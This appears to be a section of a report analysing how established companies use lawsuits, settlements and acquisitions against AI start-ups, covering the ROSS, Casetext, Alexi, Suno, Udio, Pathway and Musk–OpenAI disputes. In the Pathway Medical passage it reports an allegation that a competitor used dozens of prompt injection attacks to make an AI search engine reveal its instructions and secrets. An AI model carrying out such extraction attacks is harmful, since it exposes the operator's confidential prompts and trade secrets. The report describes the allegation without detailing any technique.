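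In the third suit, the smaller company was the plaintiff. In February 2024 Fubo, which streams live television, sued Disney, Fox and Warner Bros. Discovery to stop them from launching a joint sports service called Venu. That August a judge blocked the launch until trial, finding that it would probably reduce competition. The parties settled in January 2025, nine months before the trial date. The three companies agreed to pay Fubo $220 million, and Disney agreed to lend it $145 million. Disney would also merge its Hulu + Live TV service into Fubo and own 70 percent of the combined business, according to Axios' *Fubo and Disney to merge live TV streaming businesses* (2025).

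Here the suit raised the price of the smaller company, Fubo, because the court order gave it bargaining power. Fubo's shares rose from $1.44 to $5.06 in one trading day, S&P Global reported, though the rise reflects the value of Hulu + Live TV as well as the settlement. A week later the partners cancelled Venu, according to PPC Land. The Justice Department reviewed and cleared the merger, which closed in October 2025. Disney (2025) says that Fubo and Hulu + Live TV remain available as separate services.

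The settlement benefited Fubo's shareholders, but it deprived viewers of a trial that would have tested whether the venture was unlawful. It also gave Disney control of Fubo, which had brought the complaint.

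## Legal research: the cases of ROSS, Casetext and Alexi

Thomson Reuters sued one AI start-up that sold legal research to American lawyers, ROSS Intelligence, and bought another, Casetext. ROSS closed, while Thomson Reuters still sells Casetext's AI assistant. A third start-up, Alexi, is still open but says it has lost most of its staff because of a lawsuit by its data supplier, Fastcase. All three needed the text of court decisions, and much of the conflict is about how they could get and use it.

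### Public law in private databases

Anyone may copy a US court's opinion because nobody owns it, but few companies have collected them all. The early United States had few official publishers of court decisions, so commercial publishers published them instead, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. One of them, West, dates from 1882, according to National Magazine's *The battle for legal information*, and is now part of Thomson Reuters.

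West's online service, Westlaw, adds its editors' work to the opinions. The most important addition is the *headnote*, a summary of one point of law in an opinion, which editors try to keep under 800 characters. A reader who clicks on a headnote goes straight to the passage it summarises. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes and in West's index of legal topics, but not in the opinions.

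In its court filing against Fastcase, Alexi (2026) alleges that only three companies have a comprehensive database of US law: Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Fastcase. Clio, a Canadian company that sells software for running a law firm, has owned Fastcase since November 2025. Clio's finance chief also said there were three, and predicted that "competitors are going to find it increasingly difficult to compete against that database". Both companies have reasons to call the data scarce, since Alexi is bringing an antitrust claim and Clio had just paid a lot for the database.

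The number of comprehensive collections depends on what "comprehensive" means. Alexi's definition includes old and unpublished decisions, which it says would take years or decades to gather. Smaller collections exist, some of them free. Free Law Project (2025), a nonprofit that publishes court opinions online, filed a brief in the ROSS case with other nonprofits and start-ups, arguing that limits on the use of legal information threaten innovation.

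An AI legal research tool needs a feed of case law that software can query automatically. According to Alexi, Westlaw and LexisNexis generally do not sell such feeds to independent AI companies, but Fastcase did. Another supplier, Casemaker, licensed its opinions to ROSS in 2017 and merged with Fastcase at the end of 2020. Fastcase merged with the legal publisher vLex in 2023. Clio then bought the combined company for $1 billion, the largest purchase in its history, according to National Magazine's *How Clio's big moves in AI could affect legal practice*. If Alexi is right about Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main remaining supplier of case law to AI start-ups now belongs to a company that sells its own AI tools to lawyers.

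### How ROSS trained its search tool

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering a competition to use IBM's Watson computer to solve problems. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English instead of guessing keywords. ROSS's program answered by returning passages from a bank of about ten million opinions. It did not write its own text, so it was not generative AI.

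ROSS's program needed thousands of worked examples to learn which passages answer which questions. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence to use Westlaw, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, an account of the case by the law firm Stevens & Lee. ROSS instead hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

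The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. ROSS therefore got the editors' wording and their judgment about which passage supports which point of law. According to lawyer Bob Ambrogi's legal technology blog, LawSites, Thomson Reuters alleged that LegalEase's use of Westlaw rose from about 6,000 transactions a month to 236,000.

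ROSS competed openly with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two products at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

### A suit that closed ROSS and then succeeded

On 6 May 2020, Thomson Reuters (2020) sued ROSS for copyright infringement and for interfering with its contracts. ROSS announced in December that it would close, saying the suit had left it unable to raise money. Its service went offline on 31 January 2021.

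The courts took much longer. In September 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas decided that a jury should hear the case. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start and asked both sides for new arguments. According to the ABA Journal, he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He also rejected ROSS's defence of *fair use*, the US rule that lets people copy copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the owner's market.

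An expert for ROSS examined 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the questions in the memos but differed from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The appeal came before a final judgment, so other parts of the case remain open.

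Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, reasoned that ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and hoped to compete with it directly. According to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026), the judges also saw a growing market in licences to train AI on headnotes, although Thomson Reuters does not grant any. A new competitor can therefore lose partly because its copying might harm a licensing market that the owner has not opened.

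This reasoning weakens the defence of entrants that compete directly with the copyright owner. ROSS mattered for competition policy because it was a substitute for Westlaw, but that also counted against it in copyright law. An AI company that trained on the same headnotes for an unrelated product would have had a stronger defence and posed less of a threat to Westlaw.

Some copyright specialists think the court was wrong. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine (unrelated to company mergers), under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote has to state a court's decision accurately in a sentence or two, and West's guidelines tell editors to generally follow the court's language. The judges nevertheless found the headnotes creative enough to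 protect.

The ruling binds only courts in the Third Circuit, and the judges stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

Even if Thomson Reuters sued to remove an entrant, the ruling shows that its copyright claim was not a sham, because a claim that wins cannot be baseless. If the copying gave ROSS part of its value, as the ruling implies, Thomson Reuters was also entitled to some of what ROSS's owners lost.

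The ruling against ROSS makes its closure harder to justify, because the company shut down four years before any judge ruled against it. Investors could not have known in 2020 how the case would end, so a much weaker claim might have scared them off too. Judge Bibas himself first thought that a jury should decide the case.

A quick defeat might not have closed the company either. ROSS used the headnotes to help train its program, but the opinions the program showed customers came from elsewhere. With enough money, ROSS could perhaps have paid damages and retrained the program on questions written from scratch. Customers lost the product because ROSS could not afford to keep going until the court decided.

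The evidence that the suit cut off ROSS's funding comes mostly from ROSS's own statement. ROSS had an obvious reason to blame Thomson Reuters, and investors may have had other doubts about the company. Clio has since alleged that ROSS stopped paying a data supplier by mid-2020. If so, ROSS was probably short of cash within weeks of the suit, which would suggest some of its troubles began earlier. ROSS says it paid every invoice it received.

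ROSS brought its own antitrust claims, accusing Thomson Reuters of *tying*, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. ROSS said lawyers who wanted Westlaw's database of public law had to take its search tool too. Judge Leonard Stark refused Thomson Reuters's request to dismiss the claims, partly because West had once sold court opinions in printed books, with no search tool, according to National Magazine's *Separate markets in legal information*. That suggested the database and the search tool could be separate products. But a federal judge later dismissed the claims for insufficient evidence, *Ross Antitrust Claims Over Westlaw Dismissed* reports.

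### ROSS's attempt to return

On 18 June 2026, a week after the Third Circuit heard the appeal, ROSS's co-founder Andrew Arruda emailed Clio's chief executive, Jack Newton. Arruda wrote that ROSS was restarting and wanted its supply of new court decisions restored. Clio had acquired ROSS's old contract with Casemaker when it bought vLex.

*As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that in 2017 ROSS paid $900,000 for a permanent licence to Casemaker's opinions and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. The update service renewed every three years unless ROSS gave notice to end it.

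ROSS argues that the contract renewed in 2020, 2023 and 2026 and runs until 2029. ROSS relies on a February 2021 email exchange in which a Fastcase executive suggested pausing the invoices and Arruda agreed that things were "on pause". Clio replies that the emails covered only invoicing, that the parties could change the contract only in a signed document, and that ROSS then went silent for more than five years. On 22 October 2026 Clio asked a federal court in Virginia to declare that it does not have to resume the updates.

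Clio isn't asking the court to stop ROSS from reopening or to take back the opinions ROSS already has. But those opinions stop in January 2021, and lawyers need to know whether later courts have overruled a decision, so ROSS would need a source of newer opinions. That would be difficult to find if Alexi is right that Fastcase was the only large database open to AI companies.

Clio's refusal is weak evidence that it fears ROSS, because any new owner might resist reviving a contract at 2017 prices after five years without payment. But $50,000 a year is trivial for a company that paid $1 billion for vLex, so Clio probably cares more about keeping control of the data than about the money ROSS owes.

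### The Casetext purchase

Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million in 2023, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters' $650M Buy Of Casetext Raises AI Stakes* reported. Casetext had a legal research service that competed with Westlaw, and in March 2023 it had launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers.

On 1 October 2026, two days after the Third Circuit's ruling, the Rubin Law Office of Carlsbad, California, filed a proposed class action alleging that Thomson Reuters' purchase of Casetext was a killer acquisition. According to LawFuel, the firm argues that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own, so Thomson Reuters bought its cheapest serious competitor and shut it down. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* reports the firm's allegation that Thomson Reuters closed the platform to eliminate a rising competitor.

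The best evidence that Thomson Reuters did not buy Casetext to suppress its AI is that it still sells that AI, CoCounsel, as a leading product. In October 2025, more than two years after the purchase, Thomson Reuters (2025) announced that it would offer the search technology of another start-up, DeepJudge, to law firms through CoCounsel Legal.

The old research service had closed by the time of the suit, so Thomson Reuters treated the two parts of the company differently. The replacement effect would predict that a buyer protecting Westlaw will close the research database and keep the AI assistant. A second database of the same public opinions adds little to the profit of a company that owns Westlaw, while an assistant that Westlaw lacked could add a lot.

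An innocent buyer might do the same, because running two databases of the same opinions costs more than running one. Knowing what happened to Casetext's customers would help tell these motives apart. Suppose 1,000 small law firms each paid Casetext $100 a month, and Westlaw charged $250. If Thomson Reuters closed the cheaper service and more than 40 percent of the firms moved to Westlaw, its revenue would rise even before it saved any costs. An independent Casetext that closed the service would have lost the $100,000 a month. The allegation would be much stronger if former Casetext customers had to pay far more for similar research, and weaker if Thomson Reuters offered them a comparable service at a comparable price.

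A closure planned before the purchase or carried out soon after it would also support the plaintiff, while one that followed a gradual transfer of customers to CoCounsel would look more like integration. The $650 million price is weak evidence, because the buyer was also, and perhaps mainly, paying for CoCounsel.

If Westlaw had no generative AI in 2023, as the plaintiff argues, then CoCounsel did not overlap with any generative product that Thomson Reuters was selling. Any lost competition would be between CoCounsel and whatever Thomson Reuters would have built itself. Thomson Reuters could plausibly have built a rival product, since it already had an AI search function, WestSearch Plus, which it had trained on its own headnotes. But the loss of that potential competition would not make the purchase of CoCounsel a killer acquisition.

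US merger law allows challenges to purchases that have already closed. As of early December 2026, the case was at an early stage and no court had ruled on the allegations.

### Alexi and the option to buy the database

Alexi, a Toronto company founded in 2017, uses AI to write legal research memos. It says more than 500 law firms in the United States and Canada have used it. In December 2021 it licensed US court opinions and daily updates from Fastcase.

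The dispute is over what that licence allowed. It limited Alexi to "internal research purposes" and barred any use that was commercial or competitive with Fastcase. An unusual term also allowed anyone who bought Alexi to buy Fastcase's whole collection of past opinions (the *backfile*), with no restrictions on its use. The price is blacked out in the court papers, but Alexi describes it as nominal.

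This option could make Alexi far more valuable to a buyer without a database than to one with a database. If Alexi's business alone is worth 50 and the collection would be worth 200 to a newcomer, the newcomer would pay up to 250 for Alexi, less the nominal price of the backfile. Westlaw's owner would have little use for the option except to keep it from others. If a lawsuit convinced the newcomer that it had only an even chance of getting the data, it would pay at most about 150. Clio would benefit either way, because a new owner of the collection could compete with the database Clio had just bought.

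Alexi alleges that Clio discovered the option while preparing to buy vLex. On 20 October 2025, according to Alexi, Fastcase's founder Ed Walters, by then an executive at vLex, asked Alexi to give up the option for nothing and warned that there "would be trouble" if it refused. A week later vLex sent Alexi a notice accusing it of breaking the contract, the first such complaint in nearly four years. Clio completed its purchase of vLex on 10 November. Fastcase sued Alexi later that month and stopped the daily updates in early December.

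Fastcase accuses Alexi of breach of contract, trademark infringement and misuse of trade secrets. It mainly argues that Alexi changed its business. In 2021 Alexi sold memos that its own researchers checked, and the licence states that the data was "for Alexsei's legal memos" (Alexsei was the company's original name). Alexi later launched a subscription product that lets customers ask questions in a chat, get immediate answers and read full opinions on Alexi's site. Fastcase says this product is a research platform like its own, and that it gave Alexi a steep discount for a much narrower use.

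Alexi replies that its customers have always typed in a question and received an analysis, and that only its own software searches Fastcase's data. It adds that a ban on "commercial" use can't cover every paid product, because Alexi was already selling memos when it signed, so such a ban would have made the contract pointless from the start. Fastcase's best answer is that the licence named the memos as the permitted use, so permission to sell them didn't extend to a chat service. Alexi's reading also has a weakness, since it narrows the ban on competing to little more than a ban on reselling Fastcase's database.

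The two sides also dispute what Fastcase knew. Fastcase's *Counter-Defendants' Opposition to Alexi Technologies Inc.'s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the change a "secret pivot". Yet LawSites' *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) reports that Fastcase's own evidence includes public demonstrations by Alexi, one of them recorded for Ambrogi's video series. Alexi points out that vLex gave Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, an award for the AI tool in 2023. Fastcase answers that people were still writing the memos then, whereas Alexi says it had begun to offer fully automated ones that year. Alexi's internal records should settle that point.

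### What the suit did to Alexi

In January 2026 Alexi filed counterclaims against Fastcase, vLex and Clio. Alexi says that a buyer whose board had approved a letter of intent stopped communicating once the suit became public, that talks with others stalled, and that customers cancelled. According to LawSites, Alexi said it had to lay off two-thirds of its staff. Doble said that 2025 had been the company's best year and that a core group is still developing the product.

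Only Alexi has given this account. It would know how many people it laid off, but the cause is less certain. The suit may have frightened buyers, the loss of daily updates may have made the product worse, and law firms may have preferred one of the many competing AI tools. Alexi also alleges that Walters told possible buyers they would not get Fastcase's data. If so, that could have ended a sale even without a lawsuit.

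A Clio spokesperson said that Fastcase "categorically denies" the "baseless allegations" and described the case as a dispute about a straightforward licence. Fastcase argues in its brief that "there is no plot here" and that a plot would not matter. Under a 2024 decision by the District of Columbia's highest court, a company can end a contract over a genuine, serious breach even if its real motive was something else. If the judge agrees that Alexi broke the contract and failed to correct the breach, Alexi's contract claims will probably fail whatever Clio's motive was.

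Canadian Lawyer's *Alexi claims Fastcase lawsuit is 'sham litigation' engineered by Clio* reports that Alexi calls the case sham litigation. That will be hard to prove, because Fastcase can point to written limits on commercial and competitive use, and its reading of them is at least arguable. But the protection for lawsuits does not cover everything Alexi complains about. Ending the data feed and buying vLex are business decisions, so Alexi may be able to challenge both without showing that the suit was baseless.

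Alexi challenges the vLex purchase as foreclosure, arguing that Clio now controls the only comprehensive database that independent AI companies could license and has reason to withhold it from rivals. The finance chief's comment about competitors supports the claim about motive. But in its June 2026 brief, Fastcase still describes licensing data to legal technology companies as one of its two businesses. If other AI companies are still getting the data on reasonable terms, the treatment of Alexi looks more like a dispute over one contract. Clio's refusal to supply ROSS is a second example, but Clio claims that both start-ups broke their contracts.

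Alexi's theory about the option also has a weak point, because winning the contract case would not, on its own, free Clio from the option. Alexi says that the option survives the end of the licence for any reason, and Fastcase now admits this. A suit would help Clio mainly by discouraging buyers or by lasting until Alexi ran out of money, which is what Alexi alleges. That motive is coherent, but Fastcase would also have had an ordinary reason to sue if it believed that a customer had used its discounted data to build a competing product.

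Judge Richard Leon scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026 on the motions about the contract claims, LawSites reported. As of early December, no ruling on them had become public. The motions did not cover the antitrust claim over the vLex purchase.

### The three cases side by side

The last column gives whichever of the five outcomes for an entrant fits each company best.

| Company | What one side alleges | What a court has found or the record establishes | Closest outcome |
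|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS | Thomson Reuters tied its search tool to its database (a judge dismissed this claim); the copyright suit made it impossible to raise money | ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and its use was not fair; it closed about nine months after the suit began | A suit that ends in closure, unless ROSS manages to reopen |
| Casetext | Thomson Reuters bought it and closed its platform to remove a growing rival to Westlaw | Thomson Reuters paid $650 million and still sells CoCounsel; no court has ruled on the motive or the effect on competition | A purchase that continues the project for CoCounsel, and one that stops it for the research service |
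| Alexi | Clio used a weak contract claim to get rid of the option and drive Alexi out; Fastcase alleges that Alexi broke its licence | The option exists, and Fastcase stopped the data feed in December 2025; no public ruling on who broke the contract | None yet, as Alexi is still operating; closure or a settlement remains possible |

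## Other AI lawsuits that led to licences, bids or sales

Since 2024 record companies, a medical AI company and Elon Musk have all sued AI companies. The suits led to licences, a sale to a third company and a failed takeover bid. No plaintiff in these suits, or in those against ROSS and Alexi, bought the company it had sued, as Nuance did with Vlingo. This is roughly what research on patent suits would predict, since Michaely and colleagues found that fewer than one suit in a hundred led even to a bid by the plaintiff. Even if one suit in a hundred led to a purchase, ten suits would produce none about nine times out of ten.

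### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio sell AI programs that turn a written description into a complete song with vocals. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both start-ups for copying their recordings to train the programs. Suno acknowledged that its training data included essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, but argued that this was fair use.

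The record companies did not sell song generators, so they were not incumbents in quite the same market, but people can upload generated songs to streaming services, where they compete with the companies' own recordings for listeners. According to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026), Universal and other major labels jointly appealed in 2026 to keep AI-generated "slop" off the global charts.

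Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. The companies did not disclose the sums, and none announced that a record company had received shares in either start-up.

| Settlement | Money | Assets that changed hands | Limits on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Udio paid compensation, amount undisclosed | None announced | Users can no longer download their songs; a new licensed service is to replace the old one |
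| Warner and Udio | Undisclosed | None announced | The new service may use only artists who agree to take part |
| Warner and Suno | Undisclosed | Suno bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner | Free users can't download songs and paying users have a monthly limit; licensed models are to replace the older ones |

Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has since sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money. The Songkick sale is unusual because the defendant, Suno, bought a business from the plaintiff, Warner. Outsiders can't tell whether Suno wanted a concert service or used the price to pay Warner more.

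Suno's settlement with Warner did not end its disputes with Universal and Sony. In September 2026 Suno released v6, a model trained on songs licensed from Warner and BMG, a smaller music company. Universal and Sony argue that Suno also trained v6 indirectly on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the two companies filed another case on 18 September over 60,202 more recordings, after the judge said that these belonged in a separate case. Sony has not settled with Udio either. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* describes a second Sony case in New York, where it had already sued Udio.

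The number of recordings matters because US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. For 60,202 recordings, damages could range from $45 million to about $9 billion, though both figures would be lower if a court counted the songs on each album as a single work. A 10 percent chance of the maximum would mean an expected loss of about $900 million, more than a third of the $2.45 billion at which investors valued Suno in November 2025. A defendant in this position has good reason to settle even if it expects to win.

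Suno still raised $250 million at that valuation about a week before Warner settled, while all three record companies were suing it. ROSS said its own lawsuit made raising money impossible. Suno had a popular product and fast-growing sales, which may explain why its investors accepted the risk.

Independent artists are also suing Suno. In June 2026, Suno offered independent artists cash grants in the same week that a prominent team of lawyers joined the case, according to *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026). In Germany, Suno disagrees with a Munich court's ruling in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, and is considering an appeal, according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). The American suits depend on fair use. Their claims are serious, but the settlements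 are not evidence that the record companies would have won.

### How a settlement can control a product without a purchase

Before October 2025, Udio subscribers could download the songs they made and release them anywhere. Universal, without owning any part of Udio, then got it to keep the songs inside Udio's service, where they can't compete with Universal's recordings on Spotify.

An invented example shows why a record company would want a song generator to stop offering downloads. Suppose the generator has 100 subscribers who would each pay an extra 2 a month to download their songs, and the downloads would cost the record company 3 a month per subscriber in lost streaming income. An independent generator would offer downloads because they bring in 200 a month. A record company that owned the generator would remove them, giving up 200 a month to save 300.

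A licence can produce the same result. The record company offers to license its music, or drop its lawsuit, for 250 less if the generator removes downloads. Each side gains 50, and subscribers lose the feature. This is the replacement effect applied to one feature instead of a whole project.

The copyright claim determines whether the subscribers have lost anything they were entitled to. If training on the recordings was unlawful, the record company could have refused a licence, and subscribers are better off with a restricted service than with none. If the training was fair use, the generator gave up a lawful feature to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. A settlement ends the case before a court can decide whether the training was lawful.

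Antitrust law still applies to agreements that settle lawsuits. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a would-be competitor a large sum to settle a patent case and stay off the market. In the music settlements, any compensation goes from the defendant to the plaintiff, which looks less suspicious. But a discount on a licence can have the same effect as a payment from the plaintiff, and is much harder to detect.

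A record company can also keep control over a start-up after their dispute ends. A start-up that retires its old models and trains new ones on licensed songs needs the licence to stay in business. At renewal, the record company can raise the price or ask for new limits. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes licensing as a way to turn AI music companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers. If a start-up depends on one of three large suppliers, the threat of losing its licence can be as strong as the threat of a lawsuit.

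Some of these limits may be ordinary licensing terms. In September 2026 Universal Music Group (2026) announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for a service in which fans can remix songs by "participating artists". This resembles the terms Warner agreed with Udio, though ElevenLabs was not settling a lawsuit. However, Udio had to close off its existing product, while ArtistDirect reports that ElevenLabs's new service will run separately from its existing music generator.

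The two start-ups also got different terms, with Suno keeping limited downloads and Udio losing them. The bargaining model would predict this, because Suno had far more money and could credibly keep fighting. But Suno's deal was with Warner, and Universal may care more about keeping generated songs off streaming services. Universal has not settled with Suno.

Both products survive in some form. Suno still sells a song generator. Udio is still in business, and in August 2026 Music IP Holdings (2026) named it among the first licensees of the holding company's AI music patents. Udio's joint service with Universal was still in development that September, almost a year after the settlement.

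### Pathway Medical: a third company buys the defendant

OpenEvidence runs a free AI search engine that answers doctors' questions from medical journals. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that the suit alleged Pathway had posed as a medical provider in Florida to get into the service, then used dozens of "prompt injection" attacks. These are inputs written to make an AI system reveal its instructions or other secrets. In June, Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it speculation and an attempt to thwart competition.

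That month OpenEvidence also sued two other competitors, Veracity Health and Doximity, making similar allegations. Doximity is a much older company, best known for its professional network for doctors. In August it bought Pathway for $63 million, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*.

Taking on Pathway's lawsuit was less risky for Doximity than for most bidders, because it was already paying lawyers to fight OpenEvidence over much the same allegations. Defending Pathway as well would add little to its legal costs. The suit may still have lowered the price, but nobody has published an offer for Pathway from before February 2025 to compare with the $63 million.

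OpenEvidence could easily have afforded to buy Pathway itself, but there is no public sign that it tried. Its valuation rose from $1 billion in February 2025 to $3.5 billion in July and $12 billion the following January (Fortune, 2026). It was in the same market, but it was founded as recently as 2021, so it was an incumbent only in the sense that it was ahead.

OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025, so HealthExec's report that a judge threw it out that June appears to be wrong. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and said it would pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Doximity accused OpenEvidence of spreading misinformation and using the courts to stifle competition. Veracity settled in the autumn of 2025.

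Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the two companies settled in October 2026. The claims about Pathway will therefore probably never reach a verdict, and it is unknown whether the suit had merit.

Pathway lost its independence, but Doximity had no obvious reason to shelve its technology. By November 2026 more than 190 health systems had bought Doximity's AI products, up from 165 a quarter earlier (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*). That growth does not show how much of Pathway's work is in those products. Doctors have one fewer supplier, although the two that remain are competing hard.

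### Musk's lawsuit and his bid for OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and xAI later joined him as a plaintiff.

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a profit-making company, and in 2025 OpenAI planned to restructure so that it could raise more money. In February Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board refused. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "sham bid" and a "fake takeover bid designed to disrupt OpenAI's future". (This is a separate matter from sham litigation.)

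An offer can cause trouble even if the bidder expects a refusal. A charity that gives up control of a business has to receive a fair price for it, and state officials can check that it does. If OpenAI had planned to give the nonprofit shares worth $40 billion, its directors would have had to explain why they had turned down $97.4 billion in cash. The bid could therefore make the restructuring more expensive or delay it.

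Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stayed a charity. This supports OpenAI's view that he mainly wanted to stop the restructuring, but it is equally consistent with Musk's explanation that he wanted to protect the charity. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's claims about the bid and what OpenAI calls a campaign of harassment. Her ruling let OpenAI try to prove those claims but did not decide whether the bid was genuine.

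Musk had a commercial interest in the outcome, whether or not he was sincere. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), the law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy argues that if Musk can't control OpenAI, he is better off with it remaining a nonprofit too small to compete. But OpenAI was the established company in this market and xAI the newcomer, the reverse of the roles in the Nuance case.

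In March 2025, before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she noted xAI could not produce a statement from a single investor to support its theory that OpenAI had organised a boycott of its competitors. She later let other claims go forward, including fraud and breach of charitable trust, so the suit as a whole would be hard to call baseless.

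On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, The Decoder (2026) reports. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

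OpenAI said the campaign against it had "taken a toll", but it could still raise money, and within two months of the bid it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. When it completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. This was more than Musk had offered, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether his bid helped to increase the stake.

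### A suit that the AI company won

xAI also sued OpenAI for stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint and allowed xAI to try again. In June 2026 she dismissed the second version and did not allow a third. xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

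In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, but in trade secret cases a court can order a plaintiff that sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for $1 million from xAI on that basis in July.

OpenAI could have paid that bill many times over, so its win is weak evidence of how a start-up would have coped. Vlingo had to sell itself even though it won its case.

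A company strong enough to ignore a lawsuit can also do business with the plaintiff. In September 2026 SpaceX's AI division, the former xAI, settled an antitrust case with Apple over the use of ChatGPT on the iPhone but continued its claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Less than three months later, OpenAI signed the agreement that keeps its models in SpaceX's coding tool.

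## Deals that license the technology and hire the team

An incumbent can also license a start-up's technology and hire its team, leaving the company in place. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have all made such deals with AI start-ups since March 2024. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls such a deal "practically an acquisition" because the buyer gets the people and the technology without buying the shares.

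### How the deal works

Microsoft's deal with the chatbot developer Inflection is the best documented, because the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the agreements but blacks out the sums, so the amounts come from press reports.

Inflection gave Microsoft a *non-exclusive licence* to its technology, so Inflection could still license it to others. Engineers who change jobs can't lawfully take their old employer's code and trade secrets, and xAI sued OpenAI over an alleged case of this. A licence lets the engineers continue their work at the new company. The CMA found that the licence and the hiring together let the team continue Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft.

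Microsoft offered jobs to nearly the whole team. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, became head of a new consumer division called Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) reports that Inflection had 70 employees and that most of them moved. The American Action Forum gives 70 as the number who left, but that appears to be the size of the whole staff. In older deals made to hire a team, the new employer usually pays part of the package in instalments over several years, so that people who leave early lose money.

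The reported licence fee of $620 million went to Inflection's investors. Hutchinson cites an estimate that investors in the first funding round got back 1.5 times their $225 million and those in the second round 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those returns would total almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. Either Inflection also returned unspent money, or part of the second round was something other than cash, such as computing credit. The investors also kept their shares in Inflection, according to *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov, 2025).

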